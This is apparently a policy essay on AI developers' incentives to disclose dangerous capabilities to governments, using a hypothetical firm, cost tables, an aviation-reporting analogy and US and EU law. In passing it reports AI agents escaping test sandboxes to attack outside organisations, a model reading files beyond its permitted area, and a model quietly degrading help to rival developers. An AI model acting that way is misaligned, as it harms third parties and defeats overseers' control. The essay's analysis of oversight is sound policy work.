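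Detecting that kind of understatement would require comparing a company's report with what its engineers had found, and nobody has published such a comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI are also unusual because officials were already watching them closely, so Google and smaller developers may have reacted differently. There is also no public count of the models that companies test and use internally but never mention. Anthropic chose to publish a card for Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't going to release, but its staff had begun using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the public could read about it.

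### Public reports and private briefings

Well before the June order, developers were briefing officials privately as well as disclosing information publicly. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic accompanied its April announcement with the 244-page card and briefings to the American and British governments. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised this combination as public-spirited.

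Since then, developers' private disclosure to officials has grown. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models. Fortune (2026) reported part of the White House's unpublished review framework, based on accounts from people familiar with it. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one for review. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a government that intervenes case by case without clear rules. That gives developers a good reason to talk to officials early, because it may be the only way to learn what officials will object to.

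This supports the Commerce Department's view that the order would prompt companies to come forward. But a company could brief officials earlier and more often while still choosing which tests to show them.

The public cards have not shrunk to match, so private reporting seems mostly to have added to public reporting. Government test results are the exception. In June a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026). The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems Mythos examined, how much help it had or how serious the flaws were. The remark also appeared during the shutdown, when an alarming result helped the government's case. There is no sign that officials were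 withholding a reassuring result, but outsiders could not have known if they were.

The public cards also rely on some private evidence. METR based its assessment in the September card partly on a source it could not disclose, which made METR more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Ordinary tests can't establish an upper limit, so this may be the most valuable evidence in the assessment, but readers have to take it on trust. METR also had ten business days with the model and used a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks.

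The public can also object to things that officials might not care about. In the original June card, Anthropic revealed that Fable 5 would quietly give worse help to people developing rival AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to the passage quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. The policy was very controversial, and within two days Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to an older model. An official concerned with national security might not have objected to the hidden version if told about it in a briefing. Customers and researchers had more reason to complain, and they could do so only because Anthropic had published the policy.

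### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Some critics think developers overstate the danger of their models. If they are right, fear of state control might simply make developers' reports more accurate. A frightening warning can attract attention, impress investors and suggest that only a few careful companies should be allowed to build AI. David Sacks made this kind of criticism when he complained that Anthropic had lobbied for the regulation it later resisted.

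Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, is sympathetic to people who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing. The company began selling a version of Mythos Preview with safeguards only two months after saying the model was too dangerous for the public. Anthropic also cited safety when it began keeping customers' data for 30 days and when it limited what Fable 5 would do for rivals. The data could be valuable for training, though the company said it would not train on it, and the limits would have slowed its competitors.

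However, Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings, which are also good for business. He found Fable 5 very impressive and could accept that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. If the leaders are sincere, that answers the charge of cynicism, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are accurate, because people tend not to test a belief very hard when they benefit from it.

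The Mythos Preview warning is a useful case because outsiders could check it. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Anthropic's own figures show a similar split. When it asked models to reproduce known flaws from a general description, Mythos Preview succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on sale, did so 78.1 per cent of the time. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which scores models out of 16 on their progress towards a working attack on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

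AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and called it a step up from earlier models at a time when hacking ability was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. During the shutdown, more than 100 experts signed an open letter arguing that models of this class were not uniquely good at finding flaws, as Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports. The signatories opposed the export controls, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but Anthropic's own tests also showed a smaller lead in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Anthropic's warning seems to have been right about exploiting flaws and less convincing about finding them.

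How exceptional the model looked also depended on the test. AISI found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview, but on ExploitBench, which Anthropic ran itself, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 points, less than half Mythos Preview's average. Both results could be right, since the tests measure different skills. But a developer that can choose its tests can exaggerate a model's capabilities as easily as understate them.

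The June order made exaggeration riskier, because a company that inflates a danger may face restrictions on a model that didn't need them. OpenAI took that risk if its Critical rating for Astra was partly a boast. A company could also exaggerate its model's hacking ability while saying little about an ability that nobody wants to buy. A few inflated warnings would give officials an excuse to ignore an accurate one.

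### The European inquiries

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

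Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU was looking into both cases. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. It therefore sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

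Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

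The companies may have a legal defence because the EU's AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all.

A fine for these incidents would not necessarily punish the companies for reporting them. Agents broke into other organisations' systems, and a regulator would have grounds to investigate that no matter who reported it. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, which is a question about harm. It reportedly complained that the companies had disclosed too little. On this evidence, the Commission is pursuing the incidents themselves, and a developer that expected such requests might write a fuller report the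 first time.

The investigations could still discourage developers from disclosing incidents, even if the Commission didn't mean to punish honesty. Regulators can investigate only what they know about, and the two companies facing investigation both came forward. If a third company had a similar incident and kept quiet, it has so far avoided the letters, the legal work and the risk of a fine.

Staying silent protects a developer less when its agent has broken into someone else's systems, because the victim may notice and complain. But if an agent gets out of its test environment and harms nobody, the developer may be the only one who knows. Anthropic reported a small incident of roughly this kind in the September card. An outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 use a flaw to read files beyond the area it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was including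 it for transparency. It decided to include it about six weeks before news of the Commission's requests, and its lawyers might now advise against disclosing the next such incident.

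## Protecting developers who report honestly

A government can get fuller reports by punishing concealment or by reducing what developers lose when they report honestly. Under the calmer government in the earlier example, a warning costs Larkfield an expected $250 million ($300 million from state control, less the $50 million benefit), while silence costs it $100 million. If the government could close that gap, Larkfield would have reason to give the warning even without a fine for hiding the capability.

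The table uses invented figures to show how much different protections would help. As before, officials have a one-in-three chance of finding out about the capability without Larkfield's help, and if they know about it, they impose state control 15 per cent of the time. Silence costs $100 million in every row.

| Protection | What it changes | Expected cost of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $250 million |
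| Officials keep Larkfield's methods from its rivals | B rises by $20 million | $230 million |
| Officials may not use the report but may look for their own evidence, and succeed 80 per cent of the time | p1 falls to 0.12 | $190 million |
| A separate body receives the report and forwards two in five | p1 falls to 0.09 | $130 million |
| Companies that report face state control half as costly | L falls to $1 billion for them | $100 million |
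| The government pays companies that report half of what they lose | L falls to $1 billion for them | $100 million |
| Officials may not use the report or anything they learn through it | p1 falls to 0.05 | $50 million |

### A recipient that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

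The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if another organisation received the reports, and it chose NASA, which does aviation research but cannot suspend a pilot's licence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA fills in a form with a detachable strip that carries his name. NASA timestamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. Its analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask for information that would reveal who they are, and says NASA has never breached their confidentiality. An FAA regulation also bars the agency from using the reports, "or information derived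 therefrom", to enforce its flight rules. The quoted words stop an inspector from reading a report and then collecting the same facts somewhere else.

These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached, and sends copies of both to the FAA.

The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It may put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he can prove that he reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, did not show that he was unfit to fly, and was his first in five years. A pilot therefore gains most from reporting when he thinks somebody else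 noticed the violation.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 for 2023, or 8,841 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These numbers show that many people in aviation trust the system enough to use it, but not what share of mistakes they report. Pilots who file mainly to protect their licences may also send in many trivial reports.

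An AI developer would be hard to keep anonymous in the same way. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies could have built a model that breaks into twenty-six of forty programs, so officials could probably guess which one sent the report. NASA also notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. The nearest equivalent would be a Larkfield engineer reporting what the two-day test found. That would make it harder for the founders to hide the result, but it would not protect the company.

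It is also easier in aviation to separate the person reporting a hazard from the hazard itself. The FAA can correct a confusing approach chart without punishing the pilot who reported it, but if Larkfield reports a dangerous model, any restriction on that model costs Larkfield money, even if nobody intends it as punishment. A rule copied from aviation would stop officials from fining Larkfield based on its report, but its founders feared other consequences more than a fine.

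### Whether an AI body could stay separate

CAISI is the obvious American agency to receive developers' disclosures, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order against Anthropic. A developer that confides in CAISI is sharing information with close colleagues of the officials who could restrict its model.

Congress could create a body outside the Commerce Department to receive reports and forbid it to forward them without the developer's consent. A private evaluator such as METR could also receive them. But the Defense Production Act entitles the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" while the Act is in effect and for two years after, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. A private evaluator could promise not to volunteer a report but might have no right to refuse an order to produce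 one.

An American subpoena can't reach the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute works closely with CAISI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the two bodies published in July 2026. A developer that wanted to keep a result from the US government could not assume that it was safe to tell the UK institute.

NASA is also part of the executive branch, and its separation from the FAA depends on a regulation and an agreement between the two agencies. The arrangement has lasted partly because the FAA could lose many of the 100,000 reports that arrive each year if it used one against a pilot. But only a few companies could report on a frontier model, and one report could describe a capability that threatens the power grid. Developers know that officials would have a much stronger reason to break their promise for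 that one report.

Partial separation is more realistic. An independent body could help developers interpret their results and forward only those that met a published standard, so developers would not alarm officials with every ambiguous test. In the Larkfield table, this reduces the cost of a warning to $130 million, which is still more than the cost of staying silent. But it would help least with the most dangerous capabilities, because the body would forward almost all of those reports.

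### Limits on what officials may do with a report

Several US laws let officials receive sensitive information while limiting what they can do with it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to encourage companies to share details of cyber threats with the government and one another. Officials must withhold what a company shares from public records releases, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights. Officials may use the information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. With some exceptions, no federal, state or local agency may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. The law also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing information in the approved way.

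For Larkfield, a ban on regulatory use would reduce p1, but the Act probably covers only part of what the company would report. The Act protects information about specific threats and vulnerabilities, which should include the flaws the model found in the twenty-six programs. Whether it protects the success rate is less clear, because that figure describes the model rather than a particular attack. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence.

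The Act also doesn't keep the information from officials who could restrict the model. The Department of Homeland Security runs the main channel for reports, and the President may not give the military, including the NSA, a similar role. But the department must quickly pass reports to a group of agencies that includes the Commerce and Defense departments.

The Act also does not modify any agency's authority to protect "the national security of the United States". Those words appear in a subsection about classified information and intelligence sources, so Larkfield's lawyers could argue that they do not cover an ordinary export control. The Commerce Department could answer that its export controls exist to protect national security. Larkfield would have to report before it knew how a court would rule.

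The Act's future is also uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that this makes it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. The Act will expire again on 11 December unless Congress acts, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2 November 2026). The House's annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Before he supports a long extension, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but Larkfield can't be sure that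 the Act will protect a report made next spring.

An older programme, created by Congress in 2002 and run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), protects information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A company must submit the information voluntarily, ask for protection and certify that the information isn't normally public. The information is protected as soon as the programme office receives it, and stays protected unless the office later decides that it doesn't qualify. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* says that the government will not release protected information under public records laws, use it directly in civil lawsuits or base regulatory action on it. Federal employees who deliberately mishandle it can lose their jobs or face prosecution.

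This programme might cover Larkfield's results if the forty programs run power stations. Even then, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* prohibits only use for "other collateral regulatory purposes" without the consent of the company and the programme's manager. Securing critical infrastructure is a permitted purpose, and officials could describe keeping a hacking model away from foreign users that way. The statute, in the U.S. Code, also lets them use the same information if they obtain it independently, and unlike the aviation rule, it does not rule out using the report as a clue. The third row of the Larkfield table therefore leaves p1 at 0.12, because a ban on using the report offers much less protection if officials can learn from it where to look.

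Under the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555), officials may not publish or disclose information they have demanded from a company if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule could stop a rival from seeing Larkfield's test methods, which would remove one disadvantage of reporting. But it restricts only disclosure, so the officials who demanded the information can still act on it.

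The clause also doesn't expressly stop one agency from sharing the information with another. Until Congress deleted it in 1992, a paragraph in the same section expressly barred such sharing for information that the government's price-control office had collected by 1953, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress could use similar wording to keep a developer's report within the office that received it.

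### Lighter treatment for companies that come forward

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much leniency a regulator should offer those who report their own violations. Suppose a factory that dumps chemicals has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and paying a $1 million fine. Its expected fine is $100,000. If the regulator charges factories that confess slightly less than $100,000, the owner pays less on average by confessing. Dumping still costs him almost as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence, and the regulator no longer has to investigate factories that confess. An owner who dislikes risk also benefits from paying a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine.

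The same reasoning applies to state control, even though having a dangerous capability is not an offence. In Larkfield's case, officials could promise to make their measures half as costly for companies that report as for those that do not. A warning would then cost the same $100 million as silence. In the earlier analysis, halving L for everyone still required a $500 million fine because it also made silence cheaper. If only companies that report get the milder treatment, no fine is necessary.

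Unlike a large fine, this approach would not discourage testing. Larkfield would be no worse off if it found and reported the danger than if it never looked, so the founders' only reason to avoid the test would be the engineers' time.

However, leniency works only if silence is risky. For a model that Larkfield uses internally, p0 might be only 0.01, and reporting might bring no benefit. The expected cost of silence would then be $20 million, and officials would have to cut a reporting company's loss from $2 billion to about $133 million. A promise that generous might leave officials unable to deal with the danger.

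The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered this kind of leniency since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and meets several other conditions can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. That part is reduced by only 75 per cent if the company did not find the violation through a systematic search. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

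Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that used the policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Regulators may concentrate on facilities with more violations to disclose, so the comparison could overstate the effect of enforcement. But both results match what Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts.

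A second article by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves did so. They were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. In a 2011 study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that disclosed violations, and that these facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

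However, this evidence may mostly concern minor problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy tended to be less serious than those the agency discovered, and often involved reporting or record-keeping. A company might disclose a missing form in exchange for leniency but still hide that it had poisoned a river. Similarly, an AI developer might promptly report every small safeguard failure but not its most dangerous test result.

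An AI regulator would also find it harder to specify the leniency it was offering. The EPA can calculate a fine and take 75 per cent off, but officials who have not yet seen a model cannot say in advance what a more lenient export control would allow. They could make a narrower promise, such as that if a company reports a dangerous capability, they will allow a limited release before considering a full shutdown. OpenAI received similar treatment with GPT-5.6, but no rule entitled the company to it.

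### Paying companies for what they lose

Compensation would reduce L without preventing the government from acting. The most relevant Supreme Court case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide companies had to give the EPA safety data before they could sell their products. The law let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's product and disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, argued that this was a taking.

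The Court agreed that the data could be property, because Missouri law protected trade secrets. Whether the government had to pay for using or disclosing the data depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted them. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law had guaranteed that the agency would keep data confidential if companies marked them as trade secrets. Monsanto had reason to rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. The company had no such claim for data submitted before or after this period, when the guarantee did not apply. The Court would not block the law even for the protected data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

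The case gives developers some reason to trust an explicit promise. If Congress guaranteed that officials would keep Larkfield's testing method confidential, and officials then gave it to a competitor, Larkfield would have a good claim. But a government can avoid this obligation by saying beforehand that it doesn't promise confidentiality. If a report form warns that agencies may share its contents, Larkfield could be in the same position as Monsanto after 1978.

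*Monsanto* also protects the submitted information, but Larkfield worries more about losing sales of the model. Courts are much less willing to treat limits on selling a product, especially temporary limits, as a taking, and they have long let governments stop dangerous activities without compensating the owners. A developer would therefore need a statute promising compensation for restrictions on the model itself.

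If the government paid half the loss of companies that had reported, a warning would cost Larkfield the same as silence. Officials would also have a reason to choose restrictions that cost companies less. The government should probably not cover the full loss, since a company whose model sells badly could then exaggerate the danger and have the government pay for the model.

The hardest part would be deciding what the company lost. Suppose officials delay Larkfield's launch by a month, and a rival releases a better model after two weeks. Larkfield might have signed customers in those two weeks and kept them for years, or lost them as soon as the rival's model appeared. A new model has no sales history from which to estimate the loss, and its value can fall quickly as competitors catch up. The inventors who claimed compensation for secrecy orders often failed because they could not prove that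 the orders had prevented sales.

A fixed formula would avoid some of these arguments. For each day of delay, the government could pay a share of the average daily revenue from the company's previous model. The payment would be too low for a breakthrough model and too high for one that flopped, but the founders would know roughly what to expect before they reported. The formula would not work for a company without an earlier product. Compensating the largest developers would also be expensive, and Congress might refuse to compensate a rich company for creating something dangerous.

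### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed proposal for handling warnings about AI, predates the 2026 restrictions. It suggests a system based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws, telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. "Dual-use" capabilities are those that could serve both harmful and protective purposes. Developers and outside researchers would report them to a government coordinator, which would send the important reports to "defenders", including agencies responsible for particular risks. Congress would choose the coordinator, and some reports would be compulsory.

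In one hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield finds before launch that its model is good at cyberattacks. A coordinator puts Larkfield in touch with agencies that use the same ability to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. This would give Larkfield more reason to report, because its report would lead to repairs and perhaps a government customer, and its founders would know whom to call.

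O'Brien and colleagues recognised that companies had reasons not to report, and asked Congress for clearer legal rules to help people outside government report. Many experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for leaving something out, or too little, if they feared that a report would fall outside a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report in a set way. A list of qualifying tests would reduce that fear, though companies might then stop looking for anything not on the list.

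The clearing house could also increase p1, because it is meant to send reports to agencies that can act on them. The possible responses O'Brien and colleagues mention include government efforts to manage "international dynamics" and cloud providers acting as an enforcement mechanism. A coordinator that forwarded Larkfield's report would need rules about which responses the report could lead to. Otherwise, the founders might see the clearing house as a faster route to a shutdown.

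The United States has not built this system. President Trump revoked the reporting requirement that the proposal would have strengthened. The voluntary review of June 2026 brings reports closer to the NSA but offers developers no published protections. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and protection for employees who report risks. If Larkfield's engineers could safely go to the government, p0 would rise and the founders would gain less by keeping quiet.

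Renewing the 2015 Act may be the easiest way to protect developers as well. In the letter that Starks describes, 35 business groups argued that advanced AI had made long-term renewal more urgent because it leaves little time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could broaden the Act's definitions when it renews the law. Congress could add capability test results to the information that companies may share under protection. But unless Congress also narrowed the national security clause, developers would still risk the kind of state control they fear most.

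### Negligence and emergencies

Protection for honest reports could let careless companies escape responsibility. In the infrastructure programme, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations extends the ban on direct use in civil lawsuits to copies of a submission that the company has kept, including its own analyses and conclusions. If Larkfield submitted a memo showing that its founders had ignored a serious weakness, someone harmed by that weakness might be unable to use the memo in court. A company could even submit embarrassing documents to protect them.

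Aviation's rules avoid much of this problem by protecting people who quickly report their own honest mistakes, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect Larkfield's report of twenty-six break-ins in a contained test, but not a report that its model had attacked a real company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that saying OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" in the Hugging Face breach shifts responsibility away from human failures, including the decision to run them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was not properly isolated. A regulator could reduce OpenAI's penalty because it disclosed the breach, but the disclosure should not block an investigation or a lawsuit by the victim.

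If protection ends once an outsider suffers harm, developers will be most reluctant to report the incidents that officials most need to hear about. Aviation can tolerate this because a crash is hard to hide and investigators will come anyway. A break-in by an AI agent may go unnoticed, so a developer that reports one promptly should probably get a reduced penalty, even without immunity.

The other objection is that no government should promise to ignore a serious danger. If Larkfield reports that its model can shut down hospitals and that a thief has copied the weights, officials have to act on the report immediately. A law forbidding that would be reckless, and founders would be unwise to rely on it, because officials would look for an exception or ask Congress to change the law. The row of the table in which Larkfield loses least by warning is therefore the least believable.

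A narrower promise would be easier to keep. Officials could still act on the reported danger, but they could not use the report for anything else, such as fining the company for an unrelated paperwork offence, helping a competitor or winning a contract dispute. The Pentagon could not cite Larkfield's warning as a reason to label the company a supply chain risk after an argument about usage limits. The promise would reduce p1 only by the chance of state control for those other reasons. That chance may have been substantial for Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court when it warned officials about Mythos.

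## Detecting understatement and limiting the state's response

Even with some legal protection, Larkfield has two reasons to report only four break-ins. Officials may never learn about the other twenty-two, and if they do, the founders can't predict how they will respond. Reporting laws and outside tests can make concealment less likely to work. A published procedure can make the response more predictable by basing state control on a model's test results rather than on who gave the warning.

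### What developers must already report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

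| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Main reports | A safety framework, a summary of risk assessments at each launch, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Similar to California's | A notice that a model has passed a training threshold, a safety framework, and a detailed report on each model |
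| Who sees them | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The public and the state | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

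New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the penalties cover false statements as well as missing reports, and that only the state's attorney general can sue.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets state officials send incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government, after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security. The clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which only staff with a specific need may read. Larkfield could therefore expect more privacy for its summaries than for its incident reports, though the Act does not expressly bar officials from sharing the summaries.

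Federal law could still override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on 29 November, shows that EPIC was still disputing the federal government's power to erase such laws by presidential or agency action.

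Congress can override state AI laws, but neither of two 2026 drafts that would do so had become law by early December. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, so pre-emption would not necessarily end reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

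### How much Larkfield would have to reveal

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. At launch, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. If Larkfield's framework requires only the one-hour test, the summary can list only four break-ins. The Act forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that leaves out the other twenty-two. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

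Larkfield's lawyers could also argue that the result was unrelated to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Hacking counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes a human criminal far more effective might fall outside the definition.

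The rules on incidents have similar gaps. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must report theft or loss of control of a model only if somebody is hurt, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

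The EU's code comes closer to requiring the two-day test. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and match the effort a realistic attacker could make. A one-hour test without a debugging tool would probably fall short. Weak testing is therefore a breach in itself, though regulators would need enough expertise to recognise it. The EU's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so those duties would do less about a model Larkfield kept for its own researchers.

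### What the penalties add to the cost of silence

In the earlier calculation for Larkfield, a penalty's deterrent effect on understatement is its size multiplied by the chance of detection. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance of detection and uses the highest penalty in each law.

| Penalty | Maximum | Added to the expected cost of understatement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
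| RAISE Act, a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU, company with $1 billion in turnover | $30 million | $3 million |
| EU, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

Under the calmer government, Larkfield would prefer to give the warning only if the expected penalty reached $150 million. If its turnover is $1 billion, even the European maximum would provide only 2 per cent of that amount.

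The maximum fine for the $50 billion company would be exactly enough only if state control would cost it no more than it would cost Larkfield. A company fifty times larger probably has much more to lose. If all its gains and losses were fifty times Larkfield's, the European fine would again be only 2 per cent of what was needed.

California's maximum fine applies to large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They can incur it by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own safety framework. The law also bars smaller developers of frontier models from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. If Larkfield's revenue were $400 million, it could break that rule without facing this fine.

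Because developers must follow their own frameworks, outsiders can look for violations by comparing a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The rule could also encourage developers to promise less so that they have fewer commitments to break.

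Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, gives misleading answers to a formal request or refuses access for an official evaluation. The Commission can therefore fine a developer as much for refusing an evaluation as for hiding its result. The fine must be proportionate, so a first, minor offence is unlikely to bring the maximum.

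### Employees and investigators

Most of these penalties are small compared with what a company would lose under state control, so their power to deter understatement depends heavily on how likely officials are to discover the truth. An employee who knows about the two-day test can make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the engineer who added Larkfield's debugging tool. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.

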